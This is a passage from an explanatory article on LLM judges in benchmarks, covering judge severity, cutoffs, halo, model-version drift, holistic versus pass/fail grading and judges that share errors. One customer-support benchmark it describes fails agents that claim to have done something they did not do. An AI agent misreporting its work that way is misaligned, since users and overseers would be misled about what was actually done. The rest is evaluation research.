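Averaging several runs of the judge doesn't help much either. For nine of the twelve judges, a single run was already consistent enough by the usual standard. Averaging more runs makes the score steadier but doesn't make a severe judge more lenient.

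In a small test within the audit, eleven judges rescored 125 of the Portuguese essays, giving a single holistic score from 0 to 1,000 instead of five criterion ratings. Depending on the judge, severity shifted by up to 0.79 of a standard deviation of the human scores (roughly 140 points) in one direction and 0.41 (roughly 75 points) in the other. A developer who finds the right cut for a judge in one format therefore can't use it for that judge in the other, even on the same essays. Changing only the range of the scale can also move scores.

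### New versions and halo

A cut that suits one version of a model may not suit the next. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the Portuguese essays, and the average score changed significantly in all five:

| Change of model | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
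| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two year groups would see scores fall by 133 points without any change in the students' writing. Correcting each version with 100 anchor essays reduced this false decline to 0.1 points on average, although a single correction could still be off by about 13 points. The models ran on Amazon's hosting platform, so some of the shifts may come from the software that runs them. Users can also lose access to a model. The provider withdrew Sonnet 4 from accounts like Sunkavalli's partway through the study, so only eleven judges scored the English essays.

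Agreement with human scores clearly changed in four of the five pairs, which refuted Sunkavalli's prediction of "silent drift", in which severity changes while agreement stays the same. But a change in agreement doesn't show whether scores went up or down, or by how much. Scoring the same 20 anchor essays with both versions is more informative, and in simulations it detected each of the four larger shifts at least 86% of the time. Detecting the 19-point shift between the Opus versions required about 100 essays.

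The audit also looked for halo, the spread of an overall impression into the marks for separate criteria. Halo matters when a pass requires a minimum mark on each criterion, because a good impression can raise a weak criterion's mark above the minimum. Sunkavalli estimated how well each essay should do on each criterion, then checked whether a judge's deviations from these estimates were correlated across criteria. A correlation of 0 means no halo.

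In the planned comparison, the judges averaged 0.26 on Portuguese essays and the trained human raters averaged 0.15 on English ones. When the judges marked the same two sets of English essays as the human raters, the result reversed. The judges' median was 0.19 on one set and 0.37 on the other, while the human raters' values were between 0.36 and 0.59. Sunkavalli considers the question open, partly because the same human raters' values changed a lot depending on how they were calculated.

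There is clearer evidence that marking each criterion in a separate request reduces halo. When six of the cheaper judges did this, the median fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and halo fell for five of the six judges.

### One cut for every judge, or one for each

Many benchmarks use the same pass mark for every judge model, so differences in the judges' severity directly affect the results. In *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills*, Laskar, Singh and colleagues (2026) had five judges assess 17 models as customer-service agents in 500 simulated cases. A program computed the verdict from each judge's scores. To pass, a conversation needed at least 4 out of 5 both for following the company's procedure and for respecting its restrictions. It also had to end appropriately, without the agent claiming to have done something it hadn't.

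All five judges ranked the same three models highest, with GPT-5.4 first. But GPT-5.4's pass rate was 33.8% with GPT-5.5 as the judge and 58.6% with Gemma-4-31B. For following the procedure, GPT-5.5 gave GPT-5.4 an average of 3.25 and Gemma gave it 4.03. The pass mark lies between these averages, which helps explain the gap. Across all pairs of judges, kappa for the verdicts averaged 0.52. There were no human verdicts to help determine which judge applied the better standard.

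A small difference in a judge's strictness can change the pass rate a lot when many scores lie close to the pass mark. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on German law exams, for which federal rules set the pass mark at 4 of 18 grade points, equivalent to 50 of 100 raw points in the benchmark. On about 580 published cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 51.5 points and passed 50%, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite averaged 44.6 and passed 26%. A judge that scored Sonnet 4.6 about seven points lower would probably cut its pass rate by about half. Strictness affects the ranking of the models much less. Five other judges differed in strictness but ranked the models almost exactly as the main judge did, with rank correlations between 0.92 and 0.97.

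A judge can match people's scores on average and still disagree with them about which solutions pass. On 45 solutions that human reviewers also graded, the main judge's average score was within a hundredth of a point of theirs. But its scores for individual solutions differed from the reviewers' average by a mean of 10.8 points, and kappa for pass or fail was 0.60. The reviewers' highest and lowest scores for a solution were typically 24 points apart, so no cutoff could have produced perfect agreement.

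An alternative is to set a separate cut for each judge, as Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) did in *Benchmarking Clinical Decision Pathway Adherence in Large Language Models*. The judges rated how well each step in a model's clinical reasoning matched a step in a medical guideline, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. People then marked which steps really matched in a sample of answers from seven models. For each judge, the researchers tried a series of cuts and looked for a stable range around the highest F1.

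The cutoff for a match was 0.7 for GPT-5.4 Mini and 0.9 for the small open model Qwen3-8B, although both had the same instructions. A rating of 0.8 therefore counts as a match from GPT-5.4 Mini but not from Qwen3-8B. The cutoff was 0.2 for BERTScore, an automatic measure of text similarity that isn't an LLM judge.

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) compares judges by asking each one for a graded score, which the researchers convert to a verdict by one fixed rule. A lower cut accepts more good answers but also more bad ones, so each judge has a curve of possible results. Comparing two judges at their default cuts means comparing arbitrary points on their curves. The fixed rule prevents anyone from picking a cut that favors a particular judge.

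A developer who has already chosen a judge and needs its verdicts to match people's should use human labels to set that judge's cutoff, then check the cutoff on answers not used to set it. Someone comparing judges learns more from their results at many cutoffs.

A checklist has a cut too, and errors in single verdicts can carry an answer over it. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) uses two error rates for this. The false-accept rate is the share of absent items that the judge marks as present, and the false-reject rate is the share of present items that it marks as absent. Suppose an answer meets 6 of 10 criteria, the cut is 7, and the judge has a false-accept rate of 20% and a false-reject rate of 5%. On average, the judge will count

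$$6 \times 0.95 + 4 \times 0.20 = 6.5$$

criteria as met. If the errors are independent, the answer has a 48% chance of reaching 7 and passing.

### Wrong verdicts behind a matching pass rate

A judge can have nearly the right pass rate and still give many wrong verdicts. *QEDBench* (Gonzalez, Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 1,300 proofs by five language models for university mathematics problems. Human experts and seven LLM judges scored the proofs as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 or 1. The pass mark was 0.9, the score for a complete proof with only minor gaps in the explanation.

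The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. All seven judges passed more, from 72.2% for DeepSeek-V3 to 90.2% for Llama 4 Maverick. Llama passed 74.8% of the proofs that the experts had failed.

DeepSeek-V3 came closest to the experts' pass rate, but partly because its errors canceled out. It passed 39.6% of the proofs that the experts had failed and failed 12.3% of those they had passed, or about 13 wrong passes and 8 wrong fails in every 100 proofs. GPT-5.2 Pro's pass rate was slightly further from the experts', at 74.1%, but its published error rates imply about 18 wrong verdicts per 100 proofs, compared with DeepSeek-V3's 21.

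Converting scores to verdicts doesn't explain the judges' leniency. The judges showed the same tendencies when Gonzalez and colleagues asked them for a strict pass or fail instead of a score. Some judges evidently overlooked flaws in the proofs, and changing the passing threshold can't correct for flaws that the score never reflected.

### When the average and the pass rate disagree

A pass rate and an average score can also rank the same systems differently, because the pass rate doesn't reflect how far each score is above or below the cutoff. With a cutoff of 85, a system that scores 90, 90 and 0 on three tasks passes two of them and averages 60. A system that scores 80 on all three passes none but averages 80.

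*EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 77 everyday tasks, such as planning a trip or comparing products. The judge, GPT-5.4, scores each part of the result from 1 to 5, and a weighted average of these scores, expressed as a percentage, gives the overall score. A task passes if the overall score is at least 85% and no part scores below 3. Among 19 combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent, Qwen Code with GPT-6 Sol ranked seventeenth by average score but eighth by pass rate.

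This system passed 32% of its tasks with the cut at 85% and 10% with the cut at 95%, and only five other systems passed more at the higher cut. Its low average must therefore come from poor results on other tasks. Output in the wrong format gets zero for every part, so a few such failures would pull the average down. The average is more useful to someone who can use partly finished work, and the pass rate is more useful to someone who needs the task done.

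The choice of 85% also affects how capable the systems appear. Across all 19 systems, 53.9% of runs passed at a cut of 75%, 31.7% at 85% and 7.4% at 95%. The ranking of the systems changed much less. Its rank correlation with the ranking at 85% was at least 0.94 for cuts from 75% to 90%, and fell to 0.87 only at 95%, where two systems had no passing runs.

The minimum of 3 for each part is a conjunctive rule on top of a compensatory one. With equal weights, the medicine reply would score 92% overall if nine parts earned a 5 and the dose earned a 1, but the minimum would make it fail. In EverydayBench, the minimum changed the verdict on only 5 of 1,463 runs. The tasks have about four parts each, and with four equal parts, a single 1 lowers the overall score to 80% at best. A separate minimum matters more in longer rubrics, because one serious failure lowers the total less.

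## Cases where the verdict and the score contradict each other

A minimum score for each part catches a serious failure only if the judge scores the failed part below that minimum. A judge can describe the failure correctly and still score the part as adequate.

### A critical flaw and a score of 3 or 4

*The Last Human-Written Paper* (Liu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing the research paper with a package of files that AI agents can read and run. The package contains the claims, the experiments behind them, the code, the raw results and the approaches the researchers abandoned. An LLM judge called the Rigor Auditor reads the package and lists its findings, labeling each one critical, major, minor or a suggestion. It also scores six aspects of the package from 1 to 5 and gives an overall grade, which is supposed to follow from the average score and a minimum score for each aspect.

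To test the auditor, the researchers planted five errors in each of 23 packages.

| Planted error | Packages in which the auditor found it |
|---|---|
| A claim that cites a nonexistent experiment | 23 of 23 |
| A claim that recommends an approach recorded as a failure | 23 of 23 |
| A narrow result reworded as a universal one | 23 of 23 |
| A main claim with no statement of what would disprove it | 21 of 23 |
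| An experiment linked to a nonexistent claim | 5 of 23 |

The verdict and the score contradict each other on the second error. The auditor labeled this error critical in 22 of the 23 packages, but in all 22 it gave a 3 or a 4 for the record of abandoned approaches, one of the six items scored. On that scale, a 1 means the record contradicts the claims, and a 2 means it contains only boilerplate.

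Lowering one of six scores from 4 to 1 reduces the average by half a point, and a 1 could also fall below the minimum for that aspect. The missing deduction was therefore large enough to affect the grade.

In 17 of the 23 packages, the auditor also rounded up the average just enough to reach the acceptance cutoff. In a hypothetical example with a cutoff of 3.7, six scores that add up to 22 have an average of 3.67, which fails but would pass if rounded to 3.7. Liu and colleagues had no correct grades for the altered packages, so they can't say how many should have failed. But the rounding is an error whatever the right grade was, because calculating an average from the scores involves no judgment.

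The written scale linked the finding to a score, so disagreement about how serious the flaw is can't justify the 3s and 4s. A halo effect is one possible explanation, since the rest of the record may have looked sound, but the experiment didn't test this.

### A good match that counts as incorrect

*RECITE* (Ro and Abbasi-Asl, 2026) tested how well language models can revise the rules about who may join a clinical trial. A model receives the old rules and a document explaining the changes. The judge, GPT-4o, compares the model's revision with the one the trial adopted. It labels the revision correct or incorrect and separately scores it from 0 to 4, where 3 means a good match with minor differences and 4 means essentially identical.

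The table shows the results for 11 of the 15 systems on 3,116 revisions. It leaves out three systems that almost always failed and one with no published figure for the label.

| System | Labeled correct | Scored 3 or 4 | Scored 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 23% | 77.0% | 27.8% |
| GPT-4o | 20% | 75.3% | 25.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 25% | 70.1% | 30.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 18% | 69.7% | 22.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4% | 66.5% | 5.8% |
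| Gemma 2 27B | 23% | 63.7% | 27.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 18% | 63.1% | 22.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 38% | 61.6% | 37.2% |
| Qwen3 32B | 35% | 60.8% | 34.6% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 9% | 49.5% | 12.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 4% | 19.9% | 4.8% |

At least 55% of GPT-4o's revisions scored 3 or 4 but were labeled "incorrect". The share labeled correct is much closer to the share that scored 4, differing from it by less than 6 percentage points for every system. The judge apparently applied "correct" only to revisions that were "essentially identical", which puts the cutoff between 3 and 4. A reader who sees "good match with minor differences" would probably put the cutoff between 2 and 3.

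Moving the cutoff also changes which system looks best. Llama 3.1 70B ranks first by the label but eighth by the share of revisions that scored 3 or 4. GPT-4.1 and Gemma 2 2B tie at 4% by the label, although GPT-4.1 produced more than three times as many good matches. GPT-4.1 scored exactly 3 on 60.7% of its revisions, compared with only 24.4% for Llama, so moving the cutoff above 3 removes nearly all of GPT-4.1's passes.

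Changing the cutoff score can't resolve every conflict. The judge gave 25.0% of GPT-4o's revisions a 4 but labeled only 20% correct, so it must have labeled about a fifth of the "essentially identical" revisions incorrect. It marked several revisions in each request and returned all the marks in one list, so it may have mixed some of them up, though the published totals can't confirm this.

Ro and Abbasi-Asl compared the judge with ten experts on 200 pairs of ratings. Kappa was 0.29 for the labels, while weighted kappa, which counts near misses as partial agreement, was 0.69 for the scores, so they chose the score as their main measure. The low kappa for the labels may reflect a different cutoff for acceptance rather than a misunderstanding of the revisions. Suppose experts accept 75% of a set of revisions, and a judge ranks them exactly as the experts do but accepts only the top 20%. The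 two would agree on 45% of the labels, and kappa would be 0.15. Converting the judge's existing scores to labels with a cutoff at 3 and comparing these with the experts' labels would show how much of the disagreement comes from the cutoff.

### A "major error" and 11 points out of 14

In *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), four LLM judges used step-by-step rubrics to mark 224 exam answers by high-school students. One student, who had to simplify a trigonometric function and then prove several things about it, replaced 2 sin *x* cos *x* with 2 sin 2*x* instead of sin 2*x*. Gemini 3 Pro called the mistake a "Major Error" but gave the answer 11 points out of 14, while the human expert gave it 2.

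Gemini's explanation refers to "error carried forward", a common marking convention in which a teacher deducts points for a mistake once and gives credit for later steps that are otherwise correct. The expert gave no credit for the later work because the student had analyzed the wrong function. Unlike the Rigor Auditor's scores, Gemini's 11 follows from the policy in its explanation, but that policy is more generous than the expert's.

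In another answer, the student checked only the first few terms of a sequence instead of proving the general case, and left a term out of a sum. Gemini identified both faults. It deducted one point in the first part and three in the second, for a total score of 10. The expert scored the answer 5.

At least one of Gemini's generous scores has a different cause, a disagreement with the expert about what the answer contained. The student wrote "By the Law of Cosines, *a* = *b* = *c* = 3" without showing any algebra. Gemini inferred that the student had done the missing steps and gave full marks, while the expert marked only what was on the page and gave 9.

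Ambiguous rubrics don't explain the gap between judges and experts. When a second person marked 50 of the answers, the scores matched exactly in 82% of cases and never differed by 2 points or more. Gemini matched the expert in 37.7% of cases and was off by at least 2 points in 28.7%. Random variation probably doesn't explain the gap either, because a voting procedure with several model agents still left 31.2% of scores off by at least 2 points. That share rose to 34.8% when the judge was asked to verify its work first.

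Mao and colleagues examined the 64 answers on which Gemini and the expert differed by at least 2 points. They attributed 26 of the differences to how severely each grader treated an error, 20 to gaps in the student's logic, and 18 to skipped steps or unusual presentation.

### One answer with scores of 1, 7 and 8

In the Thai bar examination, a score can be ambiguous even when the grader follows the rubric. The grader places an answer in one of eight tiers, according to whether its conclusion is right and how good its reasoning is, and then picks a score from that tier's range. Some ranges overlap, so a score of 1 can mean a wrong conclusion with somewhat acceptable reasoning (1 to 2 points) or a right conclusion with unusable reasoning (0 to 1 point).

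A wrong conclusion with good reasoning gets 2 to 4 points, which is more than a right conclusion with unusable reasoning gets, so no cutoff on the 0 to 10 scale can separate right conclusions from wrong ones. Anyone who needs that verdict has to record the tier along with the score.

In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three trained examiners and 26 language models graded the same 15 answers. The examiners gave one answer scores of 1, 7 and 8. It reached the right conclusions in a dispute about a company's contracts, but it didn't cite the exception for people who deal with a company in good faith. The official solution treats that exception as decisive.

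The grading regulation doesn't specify how serious such an omission is. The graders saw the same fault but placed it in different categories. One examiner considered the reasoning unusable, which allows at most 1 point. The other two considered it good, which allows 7 or 8. The three LLM judges that the researchers studied most closely gave 5.5, 6 and 5.5, and all three mentioned the missing section in their explanations.

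Three of the 15 answers had this omission. The examiners' agreement was 0.36 for all 15 answers but 0.73 without those three, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same scale as kappa but works for more than two graders. Careless grading or a generally severe examiner would have lowered agreement on the other answers too.

The LLM judges mostly agreed with the two lenient examiners. On the three disputed answers, 22 of the 26 models gave an average of at least 5, and none consistently matched the strict examiner. This agreement doesn't show that the lenient reading is correct, because the regulation doesn't settle the question.

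On the disputed answers, GPT-5.4 Mini, a smaller model, wrote that the reasoning was wrong or incomplete, then placed the answers in the tier for good reasoning and gave them 7.5 or 8 points. As with the Rigor Auditor, the finding didn't affect the score. Claude Haiku 4.5, also a smaller model, wrote coherent legal analyses but gave each of the 15 answers either 3.5 or 7.5, so its scores carried no more information than a pass or a fail.

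### Good analysis, wrong conclusion

*Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology* (Diks, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) gives AI agents 24 research questions and the raw data needed to answer them. Spatial biology measures which genes are active at each location in a tissue. In one task, the agent must find the regions of a lung tumor most closely related to its distant metastases and name the biological processes that are unusually strong or weak in those regions.

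A program compares an agent's final answer with a fixed solution and passes or fails it. Separately, four LLM judges read the record of the agent's work and score it against a rubric of key decisions, such as whether the agent used the genetic markers that trace a cell's ancestry. An agent can make nearly all of these decisions correctly but still fail because it chooses one wrong process at the end.

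Only 47 of 792 runs passed. The passing runs had an average rubric score of 72.2%, compared with 45.8% for the failing ones. The rubric score had a correlation of 0.24 with a single run's result and 0.361 with the "replicate pass rate", which covers an agent's repeated attempts at the same task.

This second measure probably includes partial credit for pieces of the final answer. It can't be a pure pass rate, because it was above zero for 275 of 714 runs, while the published results show a pass in only 27 combinations of agent and task, or 81 runs. The figure of 0.361 therefore isn't strictly a correlation with verified success.

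The correlation of 0.24 also understates the relationship, because so few runs passed. If half the runs had passed, with the same averages and the same spread within each group, the correlation would have been about 0.46. A randomly chosen passing run has a higher rubric score than a randomly chosen failing run about 79% of the time, a measure that doesn't depend on the pass rate.

Noise from the judges can't explain much of the remaining conflict, since their scores correlated at 0.93 on average and differed by about 6 percentage points. Only 34.2% of the runs in the top tenth by rubric score passed. The researchers read 75 runs themselves and found two groups that scored high on the rubric but gave failing answers. In some runs, the agent had done most of the analysis and then chosen the wrong final target. In others, it had found part of the answer but left out a required item, added a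 wrong one or used a term outside the permitted vocabulary.

The rubric scores also depended on which model had done the work. After the researchers controlled for the task and the result, some models scored up to 11.6 points higher than expected and others up to 26.8 points lower. Gemini 3.5 Flash tied for the most passes but averaged 46.5% on the rubrics, while GPT-5.4, running in the same agent software, had half as many passes and averaged about 63%. The judges may have rewarded a style of working, or the rubrics may not cover every valid way to reach the answer.

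### Telling the causes apart

These conflicts can have five causes, each with a different remedy. For example, changing the passing score doesn't help when a judge model's assessment isn't based on its own findings.

| Cause | Observation that points to it | Clearest example |
|---|---|---|
| The formats assess different content | The conflict shrinks when both formats cover the same material | Agents with a good analysis and a wrong final answer |
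| The formats weigh the same fault differently | Both explanations name the fault, but correcting it changes one result much more than the other | The missing section in the Thai bar exam |
| The cut is in the wrong place | Most conflicts go in one direction, and a different cut removes them | GPT-4o's labels in RECITE |
| Random variation | The conflict comes and goes when the judge repeats the same prompt | None of the five cases |
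| The judge doesn't apply its own finding | A written rule links the finding to a score, and the judge gives a different one | The Rigor Auditor |

Repeating the judgment is a sensible first check, because unstable results make the other checks hard to interpret. None of the five cases is mainly due to chance, but a single conflict can be, since judges often give the same text a different score on a second run.

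A small edit can help show whether the holistic score weights the criteria differently from the checklist or reflects something else in the reply. In the medicine example, a developer could correct only the maximum daily dose and run both assessments again. The pass share should rise from 90% to 100%. If the holistic score rises from 3 to 9, the judge had been giving the dose far more weight than the checklist did. If it stays at 3, something else in the reply kept the score low, perhaps something that no criterion covers.

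A developer has to look at the scores themselves to identify a misplaced cutoff, because a correlation can hide a difference in severity, as it did for the judges that Sunkavalli audited. If the conflicts include both passes with low scores and fails with high scores, they must have at least one other cause.

Whether a contradiction comes from unusual weights or from the judge failing to apply its own finding depends on what the rubric specifies. The Rigor Auditor's written scale assigned a 1 to the flaw it found, so its 4 was a mistake. The Thai regulation has no rule for scoring the missing section, so neither the 1 nor the 8 breaks a rule. Gemini's 11 out of 14 is harder to classify. Mao and colleagues call it a problem of scoring policy, but if the rubric ruled out credit for the later steps, Gemini also failed to apply a rule.

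Several causes can affect the same set of results. In RECITE, a misplaced cutoff explains most of the conflicts, but not the revisions that GPT-4o rated as both essentially identical and incorrect.

### Letting a formula set the score

Liu and colleagues conclude that LLM judges should report findings and leave the grade to a program. *CXBench* already does this for overall verdicts, which become a fail if any finding is a fail. Liu and colleagues would also have the program compute the scores. They haven't tested such a version of their auditor, but the five cases give some idea of what it could and couldn't fix.

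A formula would stop the rounding. It would also give a 1 to any package whose record of failures contradicts its claims, provided the auditor labeled that error critical. The auditor noticed the error in all 23 packages but labeled it critical in only 22, so the formula would miss one.

A formula also can't deduct points for an error that the judge doesn't report. In 18 of the 23 packages, the auditor overlooked the experiment linked to a nonexistent claim, probably because it worked through the claims one by one and never listed the experiments. Liu and colleagues suggest leaving this check to an ordinary program. They say the script that checks every package's structure already does this, so rerunning it on the altered packages should have caught all 23 errors.

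*CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), which audits the medical reasoning of AI systems that work with patient records, divides the task similarly. Fixed rules handle whatever a program can check against the system's log or the policy documents. The judge, GPT-5.5, decides only questions such as whether the evidence supports a claim.

False alarms are a further risk, because a formula deducts points for each one. The test of the Rigor Auditor counted only the planted errors, so it doesn't show how many unfounded findings the auditor made. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) suggests that the number can be high. Its LLM judges had to notice when an answer relied on a clause that was no longer in force. When any finding counted as a catch, Qwen2.5 14B caught 62% of the faulty answers and a Gemma model caught 76%, but the judges also flagged a large share of the correct answers. When the finding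 had to name the replaced clause and give the right reason, the catch rates fell to 33% and 24%.

Both rules scored the same replies, so the choice of rule greatly affects the result. The stricter rule was also hard to automate. The program that applied it agreed with a human annotator on only 35 of 50 replies. When a judge writes its findings as free text, a person or program has to interpret them before a formula can use them. Fixed fields for the location, type and severity of each fault would reduce this problem, but the judge would still have to fill them in correctly.

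The mathematics exams show that the judge has to report facts rather than mark deductions. Gemini's 10 out of 14 was already the sum of its marks for the two parts, so a program that added them up would have given the same result. The program would need a finding such as "proves only the first three terms" and a rule for how many marks to deduct for it. Even then, it would have given full marks to the student who skipped the algebra, because Gemini reported that the student had done it.

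Whoever wrote the formula for the Thai bar exam would first have to decide how many points to deduct for the missing section. Every judge that noticed the omission would then give a similar score. The results would be more consistent, but they would no longer show that qualified examiners disagree about how much to deduct.

The loss is greatest when the rubric omits something important. Suppose a reply about back pain meets all ten criteria, including the correct maximum dose, but also recommends a cold remedy that contains the same painkiller, so a reader who takes both could exceed the limit. If no criterion covers other medicines, a score calculated from the criteria would be 100% even if the judge detects the danger, while a holistic score could drop to 2.

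The grading program in the spatial biology benchmark can make the opposite mistake by rejecting a valid conclusion that its designers didn't anticipate. Diks and colleagues therefore look more closely when the two results conflict. The runs they read included failures with high rubric scores and passes with low ones, and the reviewers recorded possible faults in the grading program, the rubric and the accepted answer.

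Designers who use a formula can keep some of this protection. They can give the judge a field for serious problems the rubric doesn't cover, and send any answer where the judge fills it in to a person. They can also collect a holistic score that doesn't count toward the grade, and review answers where it is far below the computed score. In the cold remedy example, a computed score of 100% next to a holistic score of 2 would prompt someone to read the reply and add the missing criterion. These checks make extra work for reviewers, some of which will go to false alarms.

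## Which format agrees better with people and between judges

Judges can share an error, so a grading format can improve agreement between judges without improving agreement with people. There is fairly strong evidence that pass/fail criteria improve agreement between judges, but the evidence that they improve agreement with people is mixed.

### Agreement between judges

The clearest result in favor of pass/fail criteria comes from Prosa, a benchmark of Brazilian Portuguese chats. Malaquias Junior and colleagues had three judges (GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 Flash and the Brazilian model Sabiá-4) grade 16 models' answers in 1,000 conversations. For the holistic format, the judges followed the WildBench method and gave a single score from 1 to 10 with a checklist in view. For the pass/fail format, they marked 12,920 criteria, about 13 per conversation. The researchers ranked the models separately for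 each judge and counted how many had the same rank with two judges. The table gives this count for the two judges that differed most.

| Method | Models with the same rank | Average rank correlation between judges | Gap between first and last model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holistic scores | 7 of 16 | 0.986 | 33.5 points |
| Pass/fail, all criteria | 14 of 16 | 0.998 | 33.3 points |
| Pass/fail, filtered criteria | 16 of 16 | 1.000 | 48.9 points |

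Counting identical ranks exaggerates small differences, because two neighboring models that trade places lower the count by two. The holistic rankings were already very similar, with a correlation of 0.986. But Gemini 3 Flash ranked Gemini 3 Pro, from the same developer, first, while the other two judges ranked GPT-5.2 first. With all the pass/fail criteria in use, even the judges who differed most disagreed only about the order of two models.

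The perfect match after filtering is weaker evidence than it seems. The filter removed 35% of the criteria, including any that the two best models failed but the worst one passed. This rule deletes verdicts that contradict the overall ranking. The researchers also applied it to the same 16 models and three judges they then used to test the rankings. Until someone tests the filtered criteria on new models, 14 of 16 is the fairer figure.

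The wider gap between the first and last models is mostly arithmetic. A criterion that every model passes adds the same amount to every score, so removing it stretches the remaining differences. If all the removed criteria had produced the same verdict for every model, the gap would have grown to

$$33.3 \times \frac{12{,}920}{8{,}408} = 51.2$$

points, slightly more than it actually did.

Shared criteria can also reflect the preferences of whoever wrote them. GPT-5.2 wrote Prosa's criteria after seeing three reference answers, including one of its own and one from Gemini 3 Pro, and both models were among the 16 that the judges ranked. All three judges put GPT-5.2 first when they used these criteria. Two of them had also put it first with holistic scores, so this doesn't prove a bias, but agreement between the judges can't rule one out. Malaquias Junior and colleagues show that pass/fail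 criteria make a ranking less dependent on the judge, but they leave a comparison with human marks to future work, so their results don't show whether the ranking is correct.

Criteria can also help judges agree on single answers. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (Lee, On and colleagues, 2025) converts Korean court judgments into trees of legal issues. In a dispute over life insurance, the top issue is whether the insurer must pay, and one of the issues below it is whether an external event caused the death. The judge marks whether a model's analysis mentions each issue and whether it reaches the court's conclusion. Ten judges applied these criteria to analyses by 12 models and also scored the analyses from 0 to 10. For the scores, they were given the full court judgment and descriptions of four points on the scale. All ten agreed more closely with the other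 judges when they used the criteria than when they gave scores.

The scoring formula may explain part of this advantage. It gives 5 of 10 points for predicting the court's final order, which is easy to check, so two judges that agree on the order agree on half the total, however they score the reasoning. The 0 to 10 scale has no such fixed component.

Two groups of lawyers also marked 44 of the analyses by issue. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.87 between the two groups, and 0.62 to 0.74 between the lawyers and the GPT and Gemini judges. The researchers examined only one LLM judge's errors in detail and found that it was too lenient, often because it treated similar legal concepts as equivalent. The lawyers never used the 0 to 10 scale, so the experiment doesn't show which format comes closer to their judgment.

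*CheckEval* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) broke broad qualities such as coherence into yes/no questions and used the share of "yes" answers as the score. This raised average agreement among 12 judges by 0.45 compared with rating each quality on a numerical scale.

Yes/no questions don't always produce closer agreement between judges. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B graded answers from InfoBench, the benchmark that breaks instructions down into yes/no questions. Kendall's tau between the two judges was 0.75 for holistic scores, 0.67 for yes/no questions asked in separate requests, and only 0.19 when each judge answered all the questions in one request.

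### Judges that make the same mistakes

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) found in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* that judges often agree when they are wrong, so agreement between judges is not a reliable substitute for human marks. They assembled nine panels of texts with human marks, including essays, dialogues and medical answers. The judges were three LLMs from 2026 and two "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer without writing any text.

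Two of the panels use pass/fail criteria and seven mainly use graded levels. On all seven, the judges agreed more with one another than with the human labels. For the three LLMs and Jev, one of the decision models, weighted kappa averaged 0.60 between judges and 0.39 with the labels. The gap was largest for ratings of assistant replies, where kappa was 0.66 between judges and 0.31 with the labels.

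Low agreement with the labels doesn't always mean the judges did poorly. On three dialogue panels and one panel of long answers, they matched the labels slightly better than a single human rater matched the other raters. They did much worse on essays by learners of English, where their kappa with the labels was 0.18 and the comparable human figure was 0.50. People gave one of the top two levels in 36% of cases, but none of the three LLMs did so in more than 4.2%. The human raters may have followed conventions that the written criteria left out, though Rao and Callison-Burch call this explanation exploratory.

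The judges also tended to make the same mistakes. The researchers compared the LLMs' verdicts with 84 wrong answers from the seven panels in which Jev was most confident. The LLMs gave the same wrong answer in 96% of their verdicts, whereas independent errors would have matched about half the time. The median of several judges' marks was never significantly more accurate than the best single judge. A developer therefore can't treat a unanimous verdict from several models as confirmation that it is correct.

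In this study's "holistic" mode, the judge reads the whole rubric at once but still marks each criterion separately, so the study doesn't compare pass/fail criteria with holistic scores.

### Agreement with people on instructions and essays

InfoBench allows a direct comparison of the two formats because the same three experts marked its answers with both yes/no questions and an overall score from 1 to 5. Huynh and colleagues used the experts' marks on 50 instructions, each answered by five models. The table gives Kendall's tau between the judges and the experts.

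| Judge's marks | GPT-4o and experts, same format | GPT-4o and experts' holistic scores | Llama and experts, same format | Llama and experts' holistic scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holistic score | 0.536 | 0.536 | 0.470 | 0.470 |
| Yes/no questions, separate requests | 0.464 | 0.474 | 0.445 | 0.421 |
| Yes/no questions, one request | 0.167 | 0.340 | 0.166 | 0.183 |

Holistic scores lead throughout, but the same-format columns are hard to compare fairly. By the researchers' description, the yes/no figures compare an expert's plain "yes" or "no" with the judge's probability of "yes". If the judge gives every question a different probability, the version of tau they used can't exceed

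$$\tau_{\max} = \sqrt{2p(1-p)}$$

where $p$ is the share of questions that the experts answered "yes". The maximum is 0.71 when half the answers are "yes" and 0.57 when 80% are, even for a judge that ranks every "yes" above every "no".

The columns with the experts' holistic scores use the same human marks in every row. In those columns, GPT-4o's agreement with the experts is only 0.06 higher when it gives holistic scores than when it answers separate yes/no questions. Those marks naturally suit a judge that also gives holistic scores, but GPT-4o's holistic scores matched the experts' shares of "yes" answers just as well, with a tau of 0.541.

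The experts' two sets of marks agreed at only 0.534, so GPT-4o's holistic scores were about as close to either set as they were to each other. No judge could match both sets perfectly, so a developer has to decide which human judgment the grade should reproduce.

When the judges answered all the questions in one request, their probabilities were heavily skewed toward "yes". In separate requests, their answers looked more like the experts'. Huynh and colleagues suspect confirmation bias, in which an early impression influences later answers.

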